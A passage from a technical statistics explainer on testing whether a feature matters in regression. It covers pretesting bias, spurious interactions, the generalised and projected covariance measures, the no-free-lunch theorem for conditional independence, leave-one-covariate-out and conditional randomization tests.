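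1. Fit the linear model and a flexible curve, and record how much lower the curve's mean squared error is.
2. Simulate new outcomes from the fitted line.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and record the difference again.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of simulated differences at least as large as the real one.

The simulation is needed because a flexible curve fits any sample a little better than a line does, even when the line is right. For his 300 points around log(1 + x), the errors were 0.0311 for the line and 0.0240 for the curve, and none of 200 simulated differences was as large as that gap. When he generated data from a truly linear function, the p-value was 0.14.

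He warns that a high p-value can mean that the line is close to the truth or that there is too little data to tell. In the earlier example of coffee and blood pressure, where a bend in age explains 1 percent of the variance, a test of the squared term would miss the bend in about four out of five studies of 100 people. Applied papers often ignore the possibility that there is too little data. *Foreign outsourcing collaboration within a developing economy’s perspective*, a study of Pakistani textile firms, reports a RESET p-value of 0.3952 and says this indicates that the model is correctly specified.

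### Dropping the curve when it is not significant

In *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a study of how many calories people eat, the researchers planned to fit a bent line only if RESET was significant. Letting a check choose the model this way raises the false rejection rate when the final test is for whether the feature matters at all.

Suppose the feature is irrelevant. The analyst first tests the squared term, keeps it only if it is significant, and then tests whatever remains. In 95 percent of samples she drops the square, and the linear term is then significant 5 percent of the time, which adds 4.75 percentage points to the false-positive rate. In the other 5 percent she tests both terms jointly. Because chance has already produced an apparent curve in these samples, the joint test rejects in about half of them and adds another 2.5 points. The total false-positive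 rate is about 7.2 percent.

That agrees with *The effects of transformations and preliminary tests for non‐linearity in regression* (Grambsch and O'Brien, 1991), which found that the procedure raises the error rate by roughly half. The increase can be larger with more flexible curves. *The dire consequences of tests for linearity*, a post on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 observations in which x and y were unrelated. Fitting a cubic spline, dropping its curved terms when they were not significant and then testing x gave a false rejection rate of 8.12 percent, compared with 5.01 percent when the curved terms were always kept.

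Keeping the curves and interactions in the model is the simplest remedy. Grambsch and O'Brien also suggest a stricter significance threshold, which they found reduces power only slightly if the relationship is truly linear.

### How a missing curve becomes an interaction

Adding product terms without squares creates a new kind of false positive. Let Y = X₁² + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ. X₂ is irrelevant to Y. Suppose an analyst regresses Y on X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂.

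For normal features centred on zero, the linear terms are uncorrelated with both the product and the square, so the coefficient on the product is Cov(X₁², X₁X₂)/Var(X₁X₂). The numerator is E[X₁³X₂] − E[X₁²]E[X₁X₂] = 3ρ − ρ = 2ρ, and the denominator is 1 + ρ². The coefficient is therefore

2ρ/(1 + ρ²)

which is 0.8 at ρ = 0.5. If the noise has variance 1, the classical t-value is typically about 6 with only 100 observations. The product stands in for the missing square because X₁ and X₂ tend to have the same sign when X₁ is far from zero. Adding X₁² brings the coefficient back to zero.

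Methodologists have therefore long advised including the squares of both features along with their product. Matuschek and Kliegl show that this protects against false interactions only when the features depend on each other linearly. In their simulations, X₁ and a hidden variable U were uniform between −1 and 1, and each dataset had 1,000 observations. The last column is the average t-value for the product over 100 datasets.

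| True μ | X₂ | Other terms in the model | Average t for X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁² | X₁/3 + 2U/3 | linear | 3.84 |
| X₁² | X₁/3 + 2U/3 | linear and squared | 0.10 |
| X₁² | X₁/3 + 2U/3 | splines | 0.12 |
| X₁³ | 4X₁² + U | linear and squared | 4.14 |
| X₁³ | 4X₁² + U | splines | 0.34 |
| X₁X₂ | X₁/3 + 2U/3 | splines | 3.46 |

In the fourth row the product equals 4X₁³ + X₁U, so it stands in for a missing cube, and squares can't prevent that.

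For the spline rows, Matuschek and Kliegl first fitted an additive model and then regressed its residuals on the product. Fitting everything at once would favour the product slightly, because the penalty applies only to the splines. However, their two-step method can underestimate a real interaction. In the last row, the interaction's true coefficient is 1, but the estimate averaged only 0.45 because the splines had absorbed part of it.

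Matuschek and Kliegl also reanalysed a survey of 7,748 young Americans, predicting how many years of education they expected to complete from their mothers' and fathers' education. The mothers' and fathers' education correlated at 0.67. With only linear terms, the interaction between them was positive, with a t-value of 11.8. With squares added, it was negative, with a t-value of −3.8. With splines, the t-value was −1.5, which is no longer significant. The two-step method can hide a real interaction, so the nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is none. Matuschek and Kliegl call the interaction ambiguous and argue that only an experiment that makes the features independent can settle such cases.

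### A dispute about what an interaction is

In "Interacting with curves", the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn simulated 300 scenarios in which two features had curved effects but did not interact. On the blog Data Colada, he reports that linear models with a product term did "awful" and GAMs did "great". He also tested the binning estimator, a popular tool in political science that splits the data into low, medium and high values of one feature and estimates the other feature's slope in each part. In several scenarios it produced a false interaction more than 70 percent of the time, because a straight line within each bin still leaves out the curve. He recommends fitting a GAM with a smooth interaction and comparing one feature's slope at different values of the other.

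The binning estimator's inventors replied in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues, 2025), objecting that Simonsohn never defined the quantity he wanted to estimate. They take one of his examples, Y = X₁² − 0.5X₁ + noise, with normal features correlated at ρ = 0.5. The slope in X₁ is 2X₁ − 0.5. Among people with a given X₂, the average of X₁ is 0.5X₂, so the average slope is X₂ − 0.5, which does rise with X₂. A version of their method that uses narrow windows instead of three wide bins recovers this average slope. They add that GAMs are impractical with many features, because the analyst has to specify where the curves and interactions might be.

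Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, answers that this average slope changes only because X₁ changes along with X₂. He imagines professors who rate applicants by the logarithm of a test score and ignore their research experience. If experienced applicants have higher scores, the binning estimator shows test scores mattering less for them, because the logarithm flattens at higher scores. If experienced applicants have lower scores, it shows test scores mattering more for them, even though the professors use the same formula for everyone.

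Both quantities can be useful, as *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) argues with an example about extreme temperatures and health. Someone who wants to know whom a general rise in temperature would hurt most should average over the temperatures that poor and rich people actually face. Someone who wants to know whether rich people are better protected should compare people at the same temperatures. The two answers agree if the effect is linear or if both groups have the same exposure. Otherwise, a linear model with a product term can get both wrong. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the average slope rises by 1 for each unit of X₂ and the slope at a fixed X₁ does not change with X₂, but the regression estimates a rise of 0.8 per unit.

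Simonsohn's comparison is the right one for judging relevance, because a feature's relevance is what it adds once the others are known. X₂ adds nothing here, even though the average slope varies with it. The objection about many features is harder to answer, because all his examples against the binning estimator have only two features.

### When is a curve a U?

A significant squared term is also weak evidence about the shape of a curve. Researchers who suspect that an effect rises and then falls usually fit a parabola and check whether the squared term is significant. *Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) shows that this test can produce false positives 100 percent of the time, for instance when the true function is log(x), which never falls.

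This happens because a quadratic regression estimates the parabola closest to the true function, just as a linear regression estimates the closest line. If X is uniform between 0 and 1 and μ = log(X), the closest parabola peaks at X = 0.8 and falls over the last fifth of the range, even though log(X) always increases. With enough data, both the squared term and the downward slope at the end will be significant. Stricter tests for opposite slopes at the two ends don't help, because they calculate those slopes from the same parabola.

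Simonsohn instead splits the data at a breakpoint and fits a separate line on each side, without forcing the lines to meet. He concludes that the relationship is U-shaped or inverted-U-shaped if the slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. His "Robin Hood" algorithm places the breakpoint to give the weaker line more statistical power and the stronger line less. The lines don't have to be correct models, because with a single feature the best-fitting line can slope down only if μ falls somewhere on that side.

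Soon after he published the method, a reader, Yair Heller, found a case where the noise was larger on the flat side of the curve and the false positive rate was about 20 percent. Sandwich standard errors fixed this problem. Two opposite slopes still can't distinguish a U from a curve that turns several times, and adjusting linearly for other features can distort both slopes if those features have curved effects.

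### The price of more terms

Adding curves and interactions helps if the analyst chooses them before seeing the data. A robust joint test of a feature's terms then has the right size in large samples, and it can detect any effect those terms can partly fit. An irrelevant feature gets nonzero coefficients only because of curvature the terms miss, and they usually miss much less than a straight line does. With few features and plenty of data, there is little reason to test a straight line instead.

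Adding curves and interactions reduces power, and the loss grows with the number of features. The last column of the table applies to a large sample with independent features and a linear true effect that a t-test in the linear model would detect 80 percent of the time.

| Features | Linear, squared and product terms | Terms that involve one feature | Power of the joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44 | 9 | 44% |
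| 20 | 230 | 21 | 30% |
| 100 | 5,150 | 101 | 14% |

With eight features, the analyst would need about twice as many observations to get back to 80 percent. Adding every cubic term (cubes, three-way products, and one feature's square times another feature) would raise the number of terms to 164 for eight features and 176,850 for a hundred.

Extra flexibility can also make predictions worse in moderate samples. Shalizi compared a straight line with a smoother on a function that bends very slightly, and the line predicted better until the sample reached nearly 500 observations, even though it was the wrong model. A GAM keeps the number of terms manageable by leaving out interactions, but then it can't find features like X₂ and X₃.

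With 100 features and 1,000 observations, least squares can't fit all 5,150 terms, so the analyst has to leave most of them out. If she uses the outcome to choose which ones to keep, and then tests them on the same data as if she had chosen them in advance, she repeats the mistake that Grambsch and O'Brien described, with thousands of terms instead of one.

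## Can relevance be tested with flexible regressions and their residuals?

Machine-learning methods such as neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, can find curves and interactions in the data, so an analyst with a hundred features doesn't have to list them herself. But these models give her no coefficient to test. One solution is to use such a model only to predict from the other features, and then test X_j on what those predictions leave unexplained.

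The t-test already tests relevance with residuals. Suppose an analyst regresses X_j and Y separately on the other features, Z, using linear regressions. If she then regresses the residuals of Y on the residuals of X_j, the slope is exactly the coefficient of X_j in the full regression. The t-test therefore checks whether the two sets of residuals are correlated, and she can compute residuals with flexible regressions that don't assume linearity.

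### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, let the analyst use any regression method for both predictions. Their test has four steps:

1. Predict X_j from Z and record the residuals.
2. Predict Y from Z and record the residuals.
3. For each observation i, multiply the two residuals to get a product R_i.
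4. Compute T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R), and reject if T lies outside ±1.96.

T is the generalised covariance measure, or GCM. The average product estimates E[Cov(X_j, Y | Z)], the covariance between X_j and Y among observations with the same Z, averaged over Z. If X_j is irrelevant, this quantity is zero whatever the shapes of the functions.

The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) points out that the GCM with linear regressions is close to the classical test of partial correlation, but the two tests have different denominators. Shah and Peters give the example X = Z·N₁ and Y = Z·N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X is irrelevant to Y given Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. This gives the products of their residuals three times the variance that the classical test assumes, so that test rejects in about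 26 percent of large samples. The GCM estimates that variance directly, much as the sandwich standard error does, and rejects in 5 percent.

In the house example, the analyst would subtract from each day's values the averages for days at the same temperature. The windows feature would then reflect only the household's random choice on cold and hot days, which is unrelated to electricity use, so the GCM would be significant in only about 5 percent of large samples. If shutting the windows did save 3.33 kWh, their least squares coefficient would be zero, but the GCM would be significant in about three out of four 100-day samples.

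### Errors that multiply

The GCM also avoids falsely flagging X₂ in the example with X₂ = X₁² + U and Y = X₁² + noise. Flexible regressions of X₂ and Y on X₁ remove the parabola from both, leaving U and the noise as residuals, which are uncorrelated. In practice neither regression will be exact, so the table shows what happens when some of the parabola remains in the residuals.

| Regression for X₂ | Regression for Y | Typical T, 100 observations | Typical T, 10,000 observations |
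|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | straight line | 2.5 | 25 |
| misses 10% of the curve | straight line | 0.8 | 7.8 |
| misses 10% of the curve | misses 10% of the curve | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| exact | exact | 0 | 0 |

If both regressions miss a tenth of the curve, the average product of their residuals is a hundredth of what two straight-line fits would give. That is small enough with 100 observations, but with 10,000 it raises the false rejection rate to about 28 percent. The regressions therefore have to become more accurate as the sample grows.

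Let A_f and A_g be the mean squared errors of the two regressions as estimates of E[X_j | Z] and E[Y | Z], leaving out the noise. The average product of their errors can't exceed √(A_f·A_g), and T multiplies that average by √n. So the main condition for the test to have the right size is that A_f·A_g shrinks faster than 1/n. In the third row of the table, A_f and A_g are both 0.02, so their product is 0.0004, which is well below 1/n when n = 100 but above it when n = 10,000.

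It is enough for each error to shrink faster than 1/√n. With a single other feature, a regression can achieve this for any function whose slope is bounded. More features make this harder. Under a standard result that Lundborg and colleagues use, the functions need about half as many derivatives as there are other features, so ten features require about five derivatives. Fewer can be enough if, for example, only a few of the features matter or their effects are additive.

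Statisticians disagree about whether to compute the residuals on the same data used to fit the regressions. Shah and Peters usually recommend doing so, because prediction errors on new data tend to be larger. But very flexible methods can fit the noise in their training data, so many statisticians prefer cross-fitting. In cross-fitting, the analyst splits the data into parts, say ten, and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others.

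### The same blind spot

The GCM doesn't show whether temperature is relevant. Use is the same on cold and hot days whether the windows are open or shut, so the covariance is zero in both cases.

More generally, if E[X_j | Z] is linear, the first residual is the R_j from the linear regression, and the average product estimates β_j·Var(R_j). The GCM then misses exactly the same features as a coefficient test. In the eight-feature simulation, it would miss the same six relevant features as the t-test. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which the effect is an even function and the feature has a symmetric distribution.

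A weighted version by Scheidegger and colleagues multiplies each product of residuals by a function of Z before averaging. This would detect the effect of the drug that helps carriers of a gene variant and harms everyone else, because giving the two groups opposite weights stops their effects from cancelling. But if Y = X² plus noise, and X is symmetric about zero and independent of Z, the covariance of X and Y is zero at every value of Z, so no such weighting can detect the dependence.

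### A coefficient with a clearer meaning

The quantity behind the GCM can also serve as a coefficient. Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, start from Freedman's complaint about coefficients without a clear meaning. They choose the quantity first and then work out how to estimate it. For an ordinary regression, it is

E[Cov(X_j, Y | Z)] / E[Var(X_j | Z)]

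This equals the usual coefficient if the effect of X_j is linear and does not depend on Z, even if Z has a complicated effect. If X_j is 0 or 1, it is a weighted average of the difference in mean outcome between the two groups at each value of Z. The weights are π(1 − π), where π is the probability that X_j = 1 at that Z. People with π = 0.5 count about 25 times as much as people with π = 0.01. The data contain few comparisons for the latter.

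Vansteelandt and Dukes also show that least squares in this case estimates the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted average of the same differences. The second is the same curvature term that causes false flags, which they call "not informative" about the association. For the household that saves 3.33 kWh by shutting its windows, the two parts are −3.33 and 3.33, so the least squares coefficient is zero, whereas the assumption-lean coefficient is −3.33. Kunievsky's split weights the saving differently, but its parts also add up to zero.

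The analyst estimates it by regressing the residuals of Y on the residuals of X_j, without an intercept, and uses a sandwich standard error. For logistic and similar models, she first has to convert the predictions to another scale, such as log-odds, and correct for prediction error.

Vansteelandt and Dukes simulated data on 50 people in which the effect varied with Z. Their method's 95 percent confidence intervals covered the true value 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an older method whose standard errors assume that the effect is the same at every Z.

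This answers Freedman well if the analyst wants to summarize the size of an effect. It is less suitable for testing relevance, because a weighted average of effects can be zero even when the individual effects are not, as in the drug example.

### Learning what to look for

To catch every relevant feature, the analyst needs more than the correlation between Y's residuals and X_j itself. Lundborg and colleagues use the fact that X_j is irrelevant exactly when the residual Y − E[Y | Z] is uncorrelated with every function of X_j and Z. She can't test every function, but she can use part of the data to look for a promising one. Their projected covariance measure, or PCM, works as follows:

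1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, predict Y from all the features with a flexible method. Subtract the part of this prediction that Z alone can predict. What is left is an estimate of h = E[Y | X_j, Z] − E[Y | Z], the amount by which knowing X_j changes the prediction.
3. Still on the first half, estimate how the noise variance depends on the features, and divide the estimate of h by it so that noisy observations count less.
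4. On the second half, compute the GCM with this new function in place of X_j.
5. Reject if T exceeds 1.645.

For Y = X² plus noise, a curve fitted to the first half of the data would be close to X² minus its mean, which is strongly correlated with Y. The test is one-sided because the covariance between Y and the true h is E[h²], which can't be negative. E[h²] is also the amount by which adding X_j lowers the mean squared error of the best predictor.

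For the temperature in the house example, when the windows are open, h is 3.33 on cold and hot days and −1.67 on mild days, and it is 0 when the windows are shut. Its mean square is 2.78, which matches the drop in prediction error from 18.8 to 16. If the analyst learned h correctly from 50 days, the test on the other 50 would detect that temperature matters about 80 percent of the time. The joint test with a squared term would detect it 97 percent of the time, but she would have to choose that term herself.

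If X_j is irrelevant, h is zero and step 2 produces a small, meaningless function. The numerator and denominator of T are then both close to zero, but the function's scale cancels from the ratio. Because the function was chosen without using the second half of the data, it is uncorrelated with the residuals of Y there. T is therefore still approximately standard normal if the regressions are accurate enough.

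The test's result can depend on how the data are split, so Lundborg and colleagues recommend averaging T over several random splits and comparing the average with 1.645. The average varies less than a single T, so this version usually rejects a true null hypothesis less than 5 percent of the time.

### How the projected measure performed

Lundborg and colleagues first simulated an irrelevant feature that is easy to mistake for a relevant one. They drew seven independent standard normal features Z₁ to Z₇ and set

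X = sin(2πZ₁) + 0.1 × noise, and Y = sin(2πZ₁) + noise

X is almost a copy of the wave that drives Y, so any part of the wave that a regression on Z misses will make X look useful. With 250 to 1,000 observations, the default test for a smooth term in a generalized additive model rejected far too often, even though an additive model is the right kind of model here. The PCM used the same kind of regression, but the rejection rate of its single-split version came close to 5 percent in the larger samples, and that of the averaged version stayed below 5 percent.

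In three further designs, X was relevant but the average conditional covariance was zero, so the ordinary GCM could not detect the effect. The PCM had good power in the two designs with an X² term. The weighted GCM had appreciable power in only one of them, because in the other the conditional covariance is zero at every Z. In the third design, the effect was X²Z₂, an interaction that an additive model can't represent. The PCM still had some power in larger samples because it estimates the noise variance.

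A second set of simulations used random forests, functions with interactions and 10,000 to 40,000 observations. When X was irrelevant, it now affected the spread of Y but not its average. The averaged PCM kept its false rejection rate slightly below 5 percent, while most other tests exceeded 5 percent to varying degrees. Only the PCM had good power in all three designs with a relevant X, where the effects were as small as 0.04X².

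These results are favourable, but the sample sizes show that the method can need a lot of data. A forest has to estimate both the effect of X and the effects of the other features, with only half the data available for each task.

### Tests that look for any remaining pattern

By the 1990s, econometricians were already testing mean independence without assuming a formula for the function. Tests such as Fan and Li's (1996) use kernel smoothing, which estimates a function at each point by averaging nearby outcomes. These tests can find rapid wiggles that other tests miss, but Lee and Zhang note that they need larger departures from the null hypothesis to detect smoother effects. The analyst also has to choose how wide an area to average over.

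Lee and Zhang's own test avoids both the smoothing and the sample split. They regress Y on Z with splines and then ask whether the residuals e still follow any pattern in W, the vector of all the features including X_j. Their measure takes two independent observations, (e, W) and (e′, W′), and computes

−E[e·e′·‖W − W′‖]

where the last factor is the distance between the two sets of features. If the residuals have no pattern, this is zero. If they do, nearby observations tend to have residuals of the same sign, which makes the measure positive. A wild bootstrap supplies the cut-off.

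In one simulation, Y was Z² − 1 + rX plus a little noise, and X and Z had a correlation of 0.25. With r = 0 and 200 observations, Lee and Zhang's test rejected in 6 to 7 percent of datasets at the 5 percent level. A similar test that assumes E[Y | Z] is linear rejected in 26 percent. With r = 0.1 and 100 observations, Lee and Zhang's test detected X in every dataset, while a kernel-smoothing test detected it in 1 percent.

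The drawback is that the regression's error is not multiplied by the error of a second regression. If the splines miss some of Z's effect on Y, the missing part is a pattern in W and counts as evidence against X_j. Their theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the features, whereas the PCM allows the noise variance to change.

Other recent methods test full independence. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) compares many transformations of X_j with many transformations of Y at once. ("Kernel" here means a function that measures how similar two values are, not kernel smoothing.) Earlier tests of this type relied on one regression method that is slow to tune and unreliable without tuning. The new test accepts any suitable regression method, and with tree-based regressions it often had better error rates than its competitors and similar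 or higher power.

The table shows which problems each residual test can detect, given good regressions and enough data.

| What X_j does | GCM | Weighted GCM | PCM | Kernel covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X_j² plus noise, X_j symmetric | no | no | yes | yes |
| Drug helps half the patients and harms the rest equally | no | yes | yes | yes |
| X_j changes the spread of Y but not its average | no | no | no | yes |

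A "no" in the last row is correct if relevance means that μ depends on X_j. The kernel test is the wrong choice for an analyst who wants to know whether a feature improves predictions of the average, because it can reject when the feature affects only the spread.

*Debiased Conditional Independence Tests for Causal Effects* (2026) applies an idea similar to the PCM's to a treatment that people either receive or don't. It predicts the treatment from the outcome and the other features, then tests whether the prediction is still correlated with the treatment given those other features. Their covariance with those features fixed equals the variance of the prediction, so it is never negative and is zero only if the outcome adds no information about the treatment beyond what the other features provide.

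Analysts still use the plain GCM when they need many tests. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses it to find which units in a neural network help predict a class, given the remaining units. The paper notes that the test has power only if the residuals are correlated on average.

### Why no test works for every distribution

All these methods rely on some regression performing well, and Shah and Peters proved that a test can't avoid assumptions of this kind. Suppose the other features are continuous, and a test of full independence rejects at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution in which the null hypothesis is true. Then it also rejects at most 5 percent of the time for every distribution in which the null is false. This "no-free-lunch" theorem holds at any sample size. Lundborg and colleagues note that it also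 rules out a universal test of mean independence, because such a test would be valid for full independence too.

The proof encodes one feature in the digits of another. Suppose the analyst records the temperature in degrees, and shutting the windows does save electricity. Now suppose each temperature is rounded to six decimal places, and 0.0000001 degrees is added on days when the windows were shut. Anyone who knows the exact temperature can now tell whether the windows were shut, so the windows are irrelevant given the temperature. But the data have hardly changed, so a test that flags the windows in the original data will usually flag them, wrongly, in the altered data.

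One could design a test that checks the seventh decimal place, but there are endless ways to hide the information. Shah and Peters show that for any test with power against the original distribution, at least one of these ways produces a false rejection rate above 5 percent.

Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020) give a simpler proof in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*. They divide the range of Z into narrow intervals and each interval into tiny slots, one for every combination of a small range of X and a small range of Y. They move each observation's Z to the slot in its interval that matches its X and Y, then redraw X and Y at random within their small ranges. This makes X and Y independent within each slot without moving any value far.

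The theorem does not apply if the other features take only a few values. In the house example, the temperature is just cold, mild or hot, so the analyst can compare days with open and shut windows separately at each temperature. The theorem also does not apply if she knows how X_j is distributed given the other features, as some tests assume she does.

Shah and Peters illustrate the problem with less artificial functions. They let X and Y both equal exp(−Z²/2)·sin(aZ) plus independent standard normal noise. X is irrelevant for every a, but the wave oscillates faster as a grows. For each sample size of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found an a at which the GCM with boosted trees rejected too often. If a regression missed a fast wave and predicted zero everywhere, the GCM would reject in about 60 percent of samples of 100 and in almost every sample of 1,000. More data lets the regression fit a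 given wave, but at any sample size a faster wave can still cause too many rejections.

### How much smoothness is enough?

Neykov and colleagues call the troublesome distributions "wildly discontinuous" because the distribution of X and Y jumps between neighbouring values of Z. They rule these out by requiring the distributions of X and of Y to change gradually with Z. An analyst can then sort Z into bins, measure the dependence between X and Y within each bin, and add up the results, as in the age-group adjustment but with bins that narrow as the sample grows. If the distributions could change abruptly, even narrow bins could produce the same false flags.

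They also worked out the smallest departure from independence that any test can reliably detect under such conditions when Z is a single feature. If X and Y take a fixed number of values, this smallest departure shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), so detecting a departure half as large takes about 5.7 times as much data. In a linear regression, detecting a coefficient half as large takes 4 times as much. If X and Y are continuous and their joint density has a bounded slope, detecting a departure half as large takes about 11 times as much data.

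For mean independence, Lundborg and colleagues show that a version of the PCM with extra sample splits and spline regressions detects effects as small as any test can. The smallest detectable reduction in mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4s/(4s+d)), compared with 1/n in a linear model. Here d is the number of features and s is the smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the functions have. At the lowest smoothness their theorem allows, s = 3d/4, detecting a reduction half as large takes about 2.5 times as much data, modestly more than the twofold increase in a linear model. With 20 features, however, the theorem requires the functions to have about 15 derivatives.

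In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) trace false rejections largely to ordinary errors in the regressions. They argue that the no-free-lunch theorem does not seem to explain why popular tests fail so often, so hidden digits are probably not the problem in practice. They studied a kernel test of which the GCM is nearly a special case. This kernel test can also weight different values of Z differently. They found that choosing these weights well is necessary for good power but tends to increase false rejections.

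An analyst can compare regression methods by their errors on held-out data, which is easier than judging a test's assumptions. But these errors include the noise, so they don't show how far the best method is from the truth. In the example with Y = X₁² plus noise, a regression that misses a tenth of the curve has a mean squared error of 1.02, and a perfect one has 1.00. Even with 10,000 held-out observations, the analyst could estimate that error only to within about ±0.03. Yet at that sample size, the GCM has a false rejection rate of 28 percent when both regressions miss a tenth of the curve.

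## Can relevance be tested by removing, replacing or masking a feature?

A relevant feature improves the best possible predictor, so an analyst can test relevance fairly directly by taking the feature away from a prediction model and measuring how much worse the predictions get. She can remove the feature and refit the model, replace its values with random ones, or mask it with a fixed value. These three methods test different null hypotheses and fail in different ways.

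### Removing a feature

Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, credit Lei and colleagues (2018) with the simplest version, leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

1. Fit a model to training data with all the features.
2. Fit another model without X_j.
3. On separate test data, compute the loss of both models for each observation, usually the squared error.
4. Test whether the loss tends to be larger without X_j.

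Imperfections in real models affect what LOCO tests. Both models are fixed by step 4, so a sign test on the differences in loss checks whether one fitted model usually predicts better than the other. *LOCO-AdaMP* (2026) points out that versions of LOCO built on different models test different null hypotheses, so their power is not directly comparable.

*A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance without reference to any fitted model. Its measure, ψ_j, is the predictiveness of the best possible function of all the features minus that of the best possible function without X_j. Predictiveness can be measured by R², the share of the variance of Y that the function explains. In the house example, leaving out the temperature raises the mean squared error by 2.78, and the variance of Y is 21.56, so the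 temperature has an importance of 2.78/21.56, or 0.13. The windows have an importance of 0. When predictiveness is R², the null hypothesis ψ_j = 0 is the same as mean independence.

That is not true of every measure they allow. One exception is classification accuracy, which the analyst could use for a 0-or-1 outcome. In the earlier surcharge example, the household pays on 30 percent of cold and hot days and never on mild ones, so the best guess is "no surcharge" at every temperature. Knowing the temperature doesn't improve on this guess, which is right 80 percent of the time, so temperature has zero importance even though it is relevant.

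### What goes wrong at zero importance

To estimate ψ_j, the analyst fits both functions with flexible methods, usually with cross-fitting, and subtracts one estimated predictiveness from the other. Small errors in the fits have little effect on the estimate because predictiveness near its maximum falls only with the square of the error. If ψ_j is positive and the mean squared error of each fit shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate is approximately normal and the usual confidence interval works.

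The normal approximation fails when ψ_j is zero, which is exactly the case a test needs. Write f for the fitted function with X_j and g for the one without it. The difference in squared error for one observation is

(Y − g)² − (Y − f)² = 2(f − g)(Y − μ) + (g − μ)² − (f − μ)²

If X_j is relevant, f and g remain different as the sample grows, and the usual theory for averages applies to the average of these differences. If X_j is irrelevant, f and g both approach μ, so every difference shrinks towards zero. The standard error shrinks too, and the ratio of the average to its standard error depends on which model happens to be slightly more accurate.

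Suppose the noise variance is 1 and X_j is irrelevant. The fitted functions estimate μ with mean squared errors of 0.010 with X_j and 0.012 without it, and their errors are unrelated. The average difference in loss is then 0.002, and the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.30. A one-sided 5 percent test would reject 12 percent of the time with 5,000 test observations and 69 percent of the time with 100,000. These rejections correctly indicate that the reduced model is a little less accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that X_j is relevant. If the model with X_j were the less accurate one, the test would almost never reject.

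Williamson and colleagues had found in earlier simulations that the standard test has the wrong error rate at zero importance. Their repair is to split the data, estimate the predictiveness of the full model on one part and that of the reduced model on the other, and reject if the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The noise in the two parts no longer cancels, so the standard error stays large compared with the small errors of the fits. In the example, splitting the 100,000 test observations would lower the false rejection rate from 69 to about 8 percent. (The repair does not work if none of the features help predict Y, because both estimates then have the same problem on their own.)

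The split test based on R² loses a lot of power by giving up the cancellation. Even if the analyst knew both functions exactly, the test would need about 660 days to detect that the temperature matters 80 percent of the time. With the same knowledge, the projected covariance measure would need only 50 test days.

With enough data, even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also let the analyst test whether ψ_j exceeds a threshold she considers meaningful.

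A relevant feature is also harder to detect when another feature resembles it. In the simulations of *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the LOCO importance of a relevant feature fell when its correlation with another feature rose from 0.2 to 0.8. This follows from the definition of LOCO. If Y = X₁ plus noise and the two features are standard normal with correlation ρ, removing X₁ raises the best possible mean squared error by 1 − ρ², which is 0.96 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.36 at ρ = 0.8. The drop is correct as a measure of relevance given the other features, although the paper treats it as a distortion.

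### Replacing a feature with random values

Candès and colleagues proposed the conditional randomization test, which compares the real feature with fake versions of it:

1. Choose any statistic that measures how important X_j looks, such as the size of its coefficient.
2. Compute it on the real data.
3. Replace every value of X_j with a random draw from the distribution of X_j given the other features, and recompute the statistic.
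4. Repeat step 3 many times. The p-value is the share of statistics, counting the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The null hypothesis is full independence. If it is true, the real X_j is one more draw from the same distribution, so the test has the correct false-positive rate at any sample size. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply because the analyst knows how X_j depends on the other features.

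The statistic can even come from a misspecified model. If the analyst in the house example knows how often the household shuts the windows at each temperature, she can use the misleading linear coefficient as her statistic. The real and fake windows both give coefficients around 3.33, because the fake windows are related to the temperature in the same way as the real ones. The test therefore flags the windows only 5 percent of the time.

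A poor statistic still reduces power. If she tests the temperature with its linear coefficient, the coefficients for the real and fake temperatures are all close to zero, and she will miss the effect. She needs a statistic from a model that can represent the curve.

Refitting a large model for every draw takes a lot of computation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a version that takes less, the holdout randomization test of Tansey and colleagues (2022). The analyst fits one model to training data, replaces X_j only in the test data, and uses the model's loss on that data as the statistic. This avoids refitting, but the model is trained on fewer observations.

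Both tests can go wrong if the analyst has to guess the distribution of X_j. In the earlier example, X₂ = X₁² + U and Y = X₁² + noise, so X₂ is irrelevant. If she assumes that the features are jointly normal, she will conclude from their zero correlation that X₂ is independent of X₁, and her fake versions of X₂ will not depend on X₁². The linear coefficient is about 0.5 for the real X₂ and close to zero for the fake ones, so with 100 observations she would almost always flag X₂. This is the same false flag that the t-test produces, because assuming joint normality implies that E[X_j | Z] is linear.

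A good model of Y can make up for poor replacement values for X₂. If the model has learned that Y depends only on X₁, replacing X₂ with any value barely changes its predictions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a related property, double robustness, in which either a good model or a good sampler is enough to identify an irrelevant feature.

### Shuffling a feature

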